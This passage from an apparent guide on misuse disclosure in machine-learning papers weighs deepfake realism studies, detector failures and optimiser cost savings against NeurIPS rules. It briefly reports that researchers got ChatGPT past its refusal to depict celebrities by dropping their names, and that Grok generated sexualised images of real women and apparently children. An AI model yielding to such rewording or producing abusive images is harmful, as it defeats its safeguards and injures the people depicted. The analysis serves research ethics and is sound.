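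Arguments over wording continued after the change. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that its vague language will complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on carrying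 out the policy.

Vague wording is riskier for biologists than for machine-learning authors. Under U.S. Government rules, a researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A machine-learning author who misjudges whether a path to harm is direct has usually just added or left out a couple of sentences by mistake, so it makes sense to disclose a misuse on weaker evidence than a government should need before it bans an experiment.

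The policy also permits most machine-learning research, because it does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. An author who publishes a model for designing toxins may therefore be free to do the research but still need to disclose a direct path to harm in a NeurIPS paper.

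## Image-generation quality: a consequence to point out

A better image generator is the standard example of a direct path because the research goal and the misuse both depend on realism. Researchers who work on image quality are mostly trying to make generated pictures look real, and their progress also helps someone who needs viewers to take a fake photograph for a real one. Researchers usually measure that progress with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike.

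"Quality" can also mean that a picture is attractive or follows the instructions closely, which helps a deceiver less than realism does. If greater realism makes deception easier, newer fakes should be harder for both people and automatic detectors to spot, and should need less manual editing.

### Whether people can still spot the fakes

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 96 photographs of faces and asked it to replace each person with an invented one, keeping the background and lighting. Each of 110 people then judged 96 images, half of them real. They were right 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and the researchers estimate that a typical viewer recognised a synthetic face as synthetic only 20% of the time.

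A second group scored 52% on ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities. Those who knew a celebrity's face well were no better at catching the fakes, even though knowing what the person looks like ought to help. A third group reached 58% when the researchers placed two labelled real photographs beside each image.

Training makes people somewhat better at spotting AI-generated faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested faces from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021. Ordinary viewers caught about 30% of them, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, caught 41%. Separate groups of ordinary viewers and super-recognisers, who first spent about five minutes learning telltale flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, caught 51% and 64% respectively. Viewers had done better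 in earlier studies of the previous version, StyleGAN2, and Gray and colleagues think the improved generator probably explains the difference. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on synthetic legal evidence, describes a similar drop in detection for everyday scenes generated by more advanced models.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a very different result, from an experiment in which 1,664 people saw 20 portraits each and scored 85.2% on average. The fakes came from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, so weak generators are not an obvious explanation. How the images were prepared may explain part of the difference. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of their fakes by hand to match the real photographs, whereas Kim and Kim's participants often went by texture or a painted look. In addition, two thirds of Kim and Kim's image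 pool was synthetic, so anyone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%.

Kim and Kim also found that accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people using phones. On that trend, a 60-year-old would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old.

Other results are nearer to chance. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy, though the images were chosen to be difficult. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people averaged 60% on 36 video clips of nature, film and historical scenes.

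A low score shows that current fakes are convincing, but not that better generators made them so. Testing that requires the same people to judge different generations of fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, in which about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of people talking. Some fakes came from two collections made mostly with established techniques such as face-swapping and lip-syncing, and others came from seven recent video generators. Viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the two collections, but only 52.6% of the new ones. Their accuracy on real clips hardly differed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new fakes differ in technique as well as realism.

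The clips hardest to recognize as fake came from LTX 2.3, an open video model, when it started from a frame of real video. Viewers called 25.2% of these clips fake and 24.0% of real clips fake, so in effect they couldn't tell the two apart.

The results for individual generators complicate the link between quality and deception. The table covers clips generated from text alone, and the ratings come from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

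| Generator | Leaderboard rating | Fakes that viewers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% |

Viewers spotted fakes from the highest-rated generator most often and fakes from the lowest-rated one least often. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred answers, so the exact order may be wrong. But a high rating doesn't guarantee a convincing fake of a person talking, and authors shouldn't assume that a modest benchmark score makes their model harmless.

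### Automatic detectors and manual editing

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine published detectors on the new videos. They measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. One detector scored 94.3% on the face-swapping collection but 49.8% on the new videos, and the best of the nine reached only 69.7%.

Much of the failure comes from outdated training data, since all nine detectors were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019. Retraining one of them on clips from a single new generator raised its average across all the generators from 76.0% to 82.3%. The retrained detector scored above 93% on three commercial generators whose clips were not in its training data. Newer data doesn't always help, since retraining on a different generator lowered the average to 72.3%.

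For still images, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that existing detectors do worse on pictures from two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, while a method they tested holds up better. Better generators seem to weaken existing detectors without making detection impossible. A forger can still benefit from the delay before new detectors arrive.

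Software may still detect fakes that people mistake for real. The LTX 2.3 clips that viewers could not distinguish from real video were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify. An author who has tested fakes only on people therefore knows little about whether software can detect them, and vice versa.

The saving in manual work is plausible but less well measured. To fake a celebrity photograph, Kramer and colleagues uploaded a real one with a written request. ChatGPT refused to depict celebrities by name but usually complied when the researchers left the name out. They still matched the lighting and blur by hand, but they say they did this for the experiment and a realistic picture didn't need it. Shykula and colleagues needed about 3 minutes per clip with LTX 2.3 on one data-centre graphics card, and about 33 minutes with Wan 2.2. Neither group timed a skilled human editor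 for comparison.

### Fraud, sexual images and political deception

An experiment can measure whether a fake fools people, but not how much harm fakes do outside it. The evidence for that is uneven.

Fraud has well-documented individual cases, partly because bank transfers leave a record. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. It is harder to say how much fraud depends on better images. Some schemes use cloned voices. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Synthetic faces can also be only one part of a deception, as with the fake social media accounts Gray and colleagues mention, which used the faces to look credible and then harassed people.

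Making and sharing a non-consensual sexual image is itself abuse, so nobody has to prove a later effect. In a clear recent example, around the start of 2026, users asked Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, to undress women, and in some cases children, in other people's posted photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and did not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures made from text alone, so the figure is not a count of victims. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

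Image quality was only part of the cause. Grok was also easy to use, had weak safeguards and was available on the same site as the victims' photographs. A sexual fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Realism probably makes the abuse worse because it makes the victim's denial less convincing, but the abuse doesn't depend on deception the way fraud does.

NeurIPS gives political deception as the harm in its example, and people do attempt it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites fact-checks of AI-generated pictures of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport and of Jeffrey Epstein beside a pool with prominent figures. There is much weaker evidence that such pictures change many people's beliefs or votes, or that less realistic pictures would have had less effect.

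Image quality may not be what usually limits a propagandist. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the technology, reports an earlier warning by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron that "cheapfakes", which are made without AI, already do significant damage and that deepfakes amplify it. That warning is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding, but it doesn't establish how much damage deepfakes add.

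The evidence of harm is therefore weaker for disinformation than for fraud or sexual abuse. Authors should still mention disinformation where it applies, because the direct-path rule doesn't require proof that a fake image decided an election. But if a model generates realistic images of people, a disclosure that mentions only disinformation omits the better-supported harms.

### What earlier papers disclosed

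*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) helped establish the method behind many later image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The paper appeared in the year NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory. It said that people could use generative models to fake images of "high profile figures for political purposes". It acknowledged that forgers had long worked by hand, but said that models like the one it described make the job easier and that further improvements might make detection harder.

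This was a good disclosure for a paper whose pictures were at most 256 pixels wide. The warning about detection has held up well, at least for detectors trained on older fakes. But the authors described only political fakery as a misuse and didn't mention fraud or sexual images.

The StyleGAN3 paper, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), was more specific. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a network that produces images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. In StyleGAN2, fine surface detail tended to stay fixed in place while the face moved, which made videos less convincing. StyleGAN3 fixed this. The paper listed fake portraits and propaganda videos as general risks, then said that its contribution removes "certain characteristic artifacts from videos" and could make them "more convincing or deceiving". It suggested watermarking the models and having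 social media sites check authenticity on a large scale.

A reader couldn't have worked this out from the main quality score. On the standard set of face photographs, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 2.70, while the two versions of StyleGAN3 had slightly worse scores of 2.79 and 3.07. The authors identified the improvement that mattered to a maker of fake videos, which was in the motion.

Recent disclosures vary a lot. *LTX-2* (2026), on an earlier model in the same series as LTX 2.3, says that realistic synthetic media could be misused for "deceptive or manipulative content", which is true of any video generator, and calls for clear labelling. *JavisGPT* (2025), on a model that generates video with matching sound, goes further. It names impersonation, notes that misuse may become easier as such models spread, and recommends controlled access and watermarks.

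Some authors disclose a misuse even when they have an excuse not to. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes its subject as basic methodology with no specific application, but still mentions deepfakes and points out that it tested the method on faces. In contrast, *MotionRAG* (2025) answers "NA" to the question on societal impacts, explaining that its method only improves the motion quality of existing video generators and adds no new capabilities.

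The MotionRAG answer is hard to defend under the NeurIPS example. More natural motion improves the quality of a generative model, which is the same kind of improvement that the StyleGAN3 paper disclosed four years earlier. The disclosures in these papers don't become more specific as the generators improve, though a handful of papers can't establish a trend.

### Whether the risk belongs to the whole subfield

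Many authors accept that deepfakes are a problem but say their own paper is not the place to discuss it. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges in its checklist answer that better generative models could in principle help people make deepfakes, but says the concern applies to all work on generative models and is "not specific to this contribution".

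Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 made the same point, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, for which Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read all the public reviews from that year. One reviewer of an image-generation paper found ethical issues "entirely associated with the general topic of this paper" rather than with its particular algorithm. But the reviewer added that by advancing the state of the art, the work "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem".

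The objection is partly right, but authors can describe a risk without accepting all the blame for it. It would be unfair to blame one set of authors for deepfakes, and a shared risk is a poor reason to reject their paper. Another ethics reviewer made this last point about a certain kind of GAN, writing that its misuse was not unique to that kind and did not rule out acceptance.

The objection doesn't justify writing nothing, because it compares a paper's danger with that of other papers on image generation. The specificity step of the six-step test requires a comparison with machine learning in general.

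The reply about inheritance also needs a limit. A new optimiser advances the state of the art in machine learning, so by the same reasoning it would inherit every ethical issue in machine learning. The reply works only if the misuse is closely tied to the subfield itself, as it is in realistic image generation, where researchers work directly on the property a forger needs. The study of optimisers has no such close tie to misuse.

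As a sensible compromise, Liu and colleagues encourage authors to say whether a harm is specific to their paper or shared with a wider subfield, and to start with the specific harms. They recognise that authors may fear repetition or undue blame, but argue that discussing recurring problems would help the community reduce them. They don't test that claim, but starting with the specific harms is still useful because it makes authors look for what their own paper changes.

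### When everyone already knows about deepfakes

Another objection is that disclosure is pointless because anyone who reads a paper on image generation has heard of deepfakes. Merely mentioning that deepfakes exist does indeed give these readers no new information.

People who know about deepfakes can still miss the risk in a particular paper, though. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists models that can generate realistic fake content among the topics that submissions often didn't reflect on enough. Ordinary reviewers also failed to flag some papers on generating faces or voices, which the organisers found only through a late keyword search. These reviewers were experts in the field, and deepfakes were already well known in 2021, although reviewers may be more alert now.

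A specific disclosure can also contain facts that nobody outside the project has. *Efficient Spatially Sparse Inference for Conditional GANs and Diffusion Models* (2022) reports the results of running a forensic detector on its own output. The detector scored 97.2% average precision on images from a GAN, but only 56.6% and 52.4% on images from two diffusion models. The paper attributes the low scores to differences between the two types of model and calls for research on detecting diffusion images. People who build detectors can learn from these results where detection is weak. A forger might also use them to choose a model, but could run the same kind of test privately.

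Authors can also report which visible flaws their method removes and which remain. Gray and colleagues say that the success of their training depends on such flaws. If a new generator no longer produces the middle tooth, anyone who teaches that cue needs to know. The StyleGAN3 paper includes a remaining flaw among its limitations, noting that the teeth do not move correctly when the head turns. It presents this as a technical shortcoming, but a viewer could also check for it.

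A small test with viewers would be even more informative. Before Shykula and colleagues ran one, readers could not tell from the leaderboard which generators would fool people most often. Each session used 30 short clips, which is little work compared with training a video model.

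## Training efficiency: a consequence that can usually be left out

A better optimiser makes training cheaper for everyone, including people who make deepfakes. One recent example is Muon, which updates some of a language model's parameters and leaves the rest to AdamW, an older and very widely used optimiser. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares the two on models with 60 million parameters. At the same training budgets, the Muon models' error in predicting text was 0.03 to 0.20 nats lower.

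We can express such an improvement as the computing saved when the new optimiser matches the old one's performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare training methods this way. If the old method uses an amount $C$ of computing and the new one gets the same performance from $C/f$, the "compute-equivalent gain" is $f$. An optimiser that saves 30% has a gain of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That is a plausible figure for a good new optimiser, since the choice of optimiser gave a gain of less than 2 in their experiments on small language models.

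### How the saving reaches a misuser

Someone who trains an image generator from scratch gets the whole saving, but many deepfake makers download a finished model and fine-tune it on photographs of the victim. Suppose fine-tuning takes an hour on a graphics card rented at two dollars an hour. If the new optimiser also makes fine-tuning 30% cheaper, the deepfake maker saves 60 cents.

Even that saving is uncertain. The main finding of the Muon comparison is that which of the two optimisers does better in fine-tuning can depend on the amount of pretraining data. An optimiser that is better for pretraining may therefore not help someone who later fine-tunes the model.

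Cheaper initial training helps these deepfake makers only if somebody else trains a better model and releases it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways to release a model. The developer can offer it through an online service, which lets the developer block misuse, or publish its parameters, which can't be undone. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This lag is measured mostly on language-model benchmarks, so it may differ for image generators.

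The developer who releases the generator can warn about deepfakes much better than the optimiser's author can. If the developer submits a paper on it to NeurIPS, item 10 of the checklist covers the misuse and item 11 covers safeguards for the release. A warning in the optimiser paper would duplicate one that belongs in the generator paper, because the generator is what produces the deepfakes. This argument fails if the developer publishes no paper, as companies often don't, but then the developer is responsible for the missing warning.

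### A worked example

Suppose that training an image generator costs \$100,000 and a new optimiser cuts this to \$70,000. To estimate how many more people or organisations can now afford it, one has to assume how budgets are distributed. A simple assumption is that the number of actors with a budget of at least $c$ is proportional to $1/c$, so that halving the price doubles the number who can pay. Then

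$$\frac{N(70{,}000)}{N(100{,}000)} = \frac{100{,}000}{70{,}000} \approx 1.43$$

and about 43% more actors can afford the run. Suppose also that 1,000 actors could afford it before, that ten of them would misuse the model, and that harmful and benign actors have budgets distributed in the same way. The table shows what happens if four more optimisers follow, each saving another 30%.

| Optimisers so far | Cost of the run | Actors who can afford it | Of whom would misuse it |
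|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | \$70,000 | 1,429 | 14 |
| 2 | \$49,000 | 2,041 | 20 |
| 3 | \$34,300 | 2,915 | 29 |
| 4 | \$24,010 | 4,165 | 42 |
| 5 | \$16,807 | 5,950 | 59 |

The share of misusers stays at 1%, but their number rises about sixfold. Supporters of the exemption usually focus on the constant share, and opponents on the rising number.

The sixfold figure is probably too high, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from several changes to a language model and expected a 21.7-fold combined gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain. If the five optimisers overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, the number of actors would rise about 3.3-fold. They might overlap even more, since a user normally replaces one optimiser with another instead of running them together.

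The result also depends on the assumed distribution of budgets. If the number of actors were proportional to $1/c^2$, because small budgets are much more common than large ones, a single 30% saving would double that number. If it were proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$, the same saving would increase it by only 20%.

The argument depends more on the assumption that harmful and benign actors have similar budgets. If misusers are mostly poor, so that their number follows $1/c^2$ while the number of benign users follows $1/c$, one optimiser raises the misusers' share from 1% to about 1.4%. But an optimiser's author has no way to find out how much money propagandists have, and the share could just as well fall, since some of the most capable misusers are governments that could already afford the run.

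### The case for leaving it out

Authors can leave out a generic enabling effect mainly because it isn't specific to their work. Readers would learn nothing about this optimiser from a warning about deepfakes.

An optimiser's author also has no special knowledge of the misuse. They know how quickly a network of a certain size trains, but the paper reports that anyway. Item 8 of the NeurIPS checklist asks for the computing used in each experiment and an estimate of the total, and anyone can start from those figures to work out the effect on training costs. The StyleGAN3 researchers, by contrast, knew which visible flaws they had removed from moving faces, and that was worth telling people who try to detect fakes.

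No obvious mitigation fits an optimiser either. An optimiser works the same way on a face generator and a weather model, so nobody can build a watermark or a content filter into it. Withholding it would conflict with item 4, under which a paper whose main contribution is an algorithm should make clear how to reproduce that algorithm. The lack of a mitigation is a weaker reason for leaving out training efficiency than the other two, because NeurIPS asks authors to point out a direct path to misuse whether or not they can suggest a remedy, and a warning can be useful without one.

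If every efficiency paper mentioned deepfakes, reviewers would learn to skip the passage, and might then skip the specific warning in a paper on voice cloning. This prediction could be wrong, but readers already learn little from ICML's ready-made sentence because thousands of authors can use it.

Item 10 gives authors another argument for omission, since NeurIPS lists greater efficiency and accessibility there as possible mitigations, and it would be odd to ask for a warning about every instance of them. But greater accessibility also adds misusers in the worked example. Listing accessibility as a mitigation supports the view that wider access does more good than harm overall, but it doesn't show that the harm is small.

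### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues analyse the harm that the exemption leaves out. They adapted their analysis from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe consider methods that need less data. In the version for computing, an investment of $i$ dollars buys an amount of computing $f_h(i)$, which depends on hardware prices. A training algorithm turns that computing into a model with performance $p$:

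$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

A better optimiser improves $f_a$, which has two effects. A given performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect). In the worked example, 43% more actors can reach the same performance, and someone who still spends \$100,000 gets a model that would have cost about \$143,000 before.

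The two effects together determine who gets a new capability and when. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a "Capability X" that none of them can yet afford. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large developer has developed something better. If the capability is dangerous, society can use the time between its discovery and its spread to prepare, but every gain in efficiency shortens that time.

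Training a network to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 in 2021. Better hardware accounts for part of that drop, but research on algorithms accounts for a large share.

Pilz and colleagues think that large developers could use their better models to protect everyone else in some areas, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. But they warn that this becomes harder where performance reaches a ceiling, meaning that further improvement no longer makes a practical difference. Deepfakes may be close to such a ceiling. Once viewers can't tell a fake clip from a real one, the leading developers gain almost nothing from a better generator, while cheaper training lets others catch up. The access effect may therefore matter more than usual for deepfakes, the harm that NeurIPS chose as its example.

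Pilz and colleagues also note that leading companies increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, which slows the spread to smaller actors. This counts against conference authors in particular, because an optimiser in a NeurIPS paper is available to everyone at once.

Small actors may still benefit less than the model suggests. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain in language models from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scales. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which current language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped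 developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller ones. Their experiments used small models and extrapolated the results over several orders of magnitude, so the exact split is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress so far as "largely biased toward large scales".

This is less reassuring for optimisers than for Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, with an older, simpler optimiser, the gain stayed about the same at every scale they tested, so a hobbyist would save about the same percentage as a large company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that academic laboratories already do some work on making better use of small training runs, and those laboratories write many conference papers.

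So optimiser papers do contribute to the access effect, but Pilz and colleagues don't ask for those papers to disclose it. They ask large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and governments to monitor large computing clusters and prepare defences. They also suggest that AI researchers assess the most advanced models for possible misuse, develop benchmarks and tests, and work on making society more resilient to dangerous capabilities. Their whole analysis is therefore compatible with the exemption.

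### How fast costs are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year, and fell fastest just after a model first reached the score.

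The 13-fold figure measures the price of running a finished model, so it is not evidence about optimisers. That price also depends on chips and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the same kind of price, finds a slower fall, and attributes only part of it to better algorithms.

Estimates of training efficiency are more relevant to the question but less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the computing needed to pretrain a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year, roughly the range implied by that study's margin of error. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho includes later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason, and his best guess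 is higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computing. The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Factor per year |
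|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Running a model that reaches a given score | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | The same | 5 to 10, about 3 of it from algorithms |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining to a given performance | About 2.7 |
| Epoch AI | All training for a given capability | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training for a given capability | Median 10, range 2 to 400 |
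| MIRI | Training for a given capability | About 60 |

The Rosetta Stone paper calls its own method "quite unreliable", and Ho says his guess might change from day to day. Still, nearly all the estimates put the fall at several-fold a year or more.

If training costs fall tenfold a year anyway, an optimiser that saves a further 30% lets a given actor afford a given model about eight weeks sooner. If costs fall threefold a year, it does so about four months sooner. An author who says that one paper can't make any difference is therefore exaggerating. But the calculation assumes that the saving holds in practice and comes on top of the trend. If another group would have found a similar optimiser a month later, the paper made the model affordable only a month sooner.

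Optimisers may also be a small part of the trend. Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text generated by other models. His example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. It would therefore make little sense to rely mainly on people who work on optimisers to warn the public about falling costs.

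### Reporting gains in general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose what looks like an alternative to the exemption. They focus on existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and worry that work meant to make AI safer often also makes it more capable. They call this side effect a "capabilities externality". For example, a method may detect unusual inputs better only because the model has become more accurate overall.

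They therefore recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities. For the second measurement, they suggest ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Readers can then see whether the method improves the balance between safety and capability. The X-Risk Sheet, a worksheet in the appendix, includes a question about contributions to general goals such as efficiency and optimisation.

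This proposal is for safety researchers, who might otherwise not measure the general gain their work produces as a side effect. Extending it to optimiser papers would change nothing, because they already report the general gain as their main result.

Another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's arguments is harder to reconcile with the direct-path rule. They criticise people who demand that safety research show a direct link to preventing a particular failure. This demand, they argue, overlooks the many indirect and diffuse causes of accidents in complex systems, such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture. They are discussing work that reduces risk, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to work that increases it, so indirect contributions to harm should count for something too.

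Research on training efficiency can contribute to misuse even when there is no direct path from a paper to a particular misuse. The NeurIPS rule doesn't have to be read as denying this, because it only covers what an author should write in a paper. Many small efficiency gains can together have an important effect, even if a sentence about that effect in each paper would be useless.

### Measuring the whole field

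Supporters of the exemption can reply that a cumulative effect should be measured and addressed by policy across the whole field. The reply is convincing on measurement. Estimates of training efficiency gains range from less than threefold to 60-fold a year, even though they are based on comparisons of many models. An author who has trained a few networks with one new optimiser can't produce a better estimate, and a thousand sentences saying that cheaper training might help misusers wouldn't produce an estimate at all.

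Several organisations already do this work. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a public dashboard, shows that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, the chip figure and Ho's best guess imply that a training run that costs \$100,000 today would cost about \$6,700 in a year. Using the ends of Ho's interval instead gives a range of \$1,300 to \$34,000. A government that wants to know who will be able to train a dangerous model next year has to plan for that whole range.

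The policy half of the reply is weaker, because it relies on governments acting in time. Some proposals would have them monitor any training run that uses more computing than a set threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two ways efficiency gains undermine this. The threshold has to keep falling as dangerous models take less computing to train. Eventually, someone may be able to train one on a small cluster that nobody monitors, and if a single consumer graphics card were enough, this kind of regulation would probably stop working.

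Douglas objects to dividing moral labour on the grounds that researchers can leave a problem to experts only if the experts are dealing with it. The objection applies to falling training costs, because experts are measuring the problem but haven't solved it. That gives researchers a reason to care about policy, and perhaps to speak up as a profession. They have much less reason to add a sentence to each paper, because a line about deepfakes in an optimiser paper won't give regulators the time or legal powers they may lack.

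Conferences could ask that efficiency papers report the compute-equivalent gain at the smallest and largest scales tested, instead of including a warning. These figures would show whether hobbyists or large companies benefit more. They would take one line in a table, and people who track the field could use them. Ho explains that estimates of progress are poor partly because researchers often don't know how much computing went into a model.

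### When an efficiency paper loses the exemption

The exemption should end when a paper's saving puts a named dangerous capability within reach of new actors. This is consistent with the specificity test, which starts from what a result lets someone do. An optimiser that takes 30% off every training bill has a specificity of 1 if we compare only the percentage saved, but the same percentage can change what people are able to do much more for one use than for others.

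In the worked example, the number of actors is proportional to $1/c$, so a 30% saving adds 43% more of them at every price, and no capability spreads faster than any other. Real budgets are less evenly distributed. Millions of people own a gaming computer, but far fewer can use a data-centre graphics card. A method that lets people train a certain kind of model on a gaming computer can multiply the number of possible users by hundreds, while people whose models already fitted on one save only some time. Whether a saving spreads some capabilities faster than others is therefore a practical question for methods such as LoRA and QLoRA, which make fine-tuning cheaper.

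An author should therefore disclose the effect if the author or a reviewer can name the capability, the cost of training was what kept people from having it, and the saving is large enough to let a new kind of actor afford it.

Deepfakes usually fail the second condition. People can already make them by adapting free models, so the cost of training a generator from scratch doesn't prevent people from making them. So even a paper on an optimiser that cut all training costs a hundredfold wouldn't need a warning about deepfakes.

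Authors may, however, need to disclose an efficiency gain when only a few companies have a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer spends \$50 million on a language model, finds that it gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, and decides not to release it. A year later, a university group publishes a training method that achieves the same capability for \$500,000. Many more organisations can afford that, including some that no government monitors. The group should disclose this, even if the method works for any language model and the rest of the paper never mentions biology. If the method had cut the cost only to \$35 million, only large companies and governments could afford to train the model, and the group could leave out the effect on misuse.

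Ho describes a more extreme version of this worry. If efficiency improves quickly and others can easily copy the improvements, then soon after the best models can help novices develop bioweapons, novices will be able to train such models themselves. This assumes that they can also get the data and engineering skill, which are harder to buy than computing. Still, authors have reason to ask who would gain the ability to train such models, as well as what percentage is saved.

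The severity of a possible harm doesn't by itself determine whether to disclose it. Pilz and colleagues point out that some specialised biological models need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about $10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second could complete AlphaFold's training in about three days. An optimiser that cut this to two days would hardly change who could train such a model, because anyone with the data and the expertise could already pay for three days of computing.

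An efficiency paper also keeps the exemption if its authors tested the method on faces, as long as it works equally well on other networks. If the method works only on face generators, the paper has a specific effect, and its authors should compare it with the better image generator in the NeurIPS example.

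## Results that fall between the two examples

Many results, such as fine-tuning with little compute, faster sampling from generative models and object detection, help more than one kind of network but far from all of them, so their authors can't simply follow the example of the image generator or the optimiser. Molecule-design models and attacks on machine-learning systems are difficult for a different reason, because their misuse is very close to their purpose.

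An author can estimate specificity roughly by asking what share of machine learning the result helps. Suppose a method brings the same gain $g$ to a share $s$ of all uses, including the harmful one, and nothing to the rest. The average gain is then $sg$, and

$$S = \frac{g}{sg} = \frac{1}{s}$$

A method that helps half of all uses has a specificity of 2, and one that helps a twentieth has a specificity of 20. The shares used below are guesses, but a bad guess rarely changes the answer because a half and a twentieth are so far apart.

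TMLR advises authors to replace a harmful application only when it is incidental to the paper. When the contribution is inseparable from the harmful application, as with reconstructing a person's face from a recording of their speech, TMLR asks authors to examine critically whether the merits outweigh the harms. Authors can check whether an application is incidental by asking whether the paper's main claim would still hold if they reran every experiment on something harmless. Even if it would, the paper may still have a misuse to disclose.

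### LoRA and QLoRA

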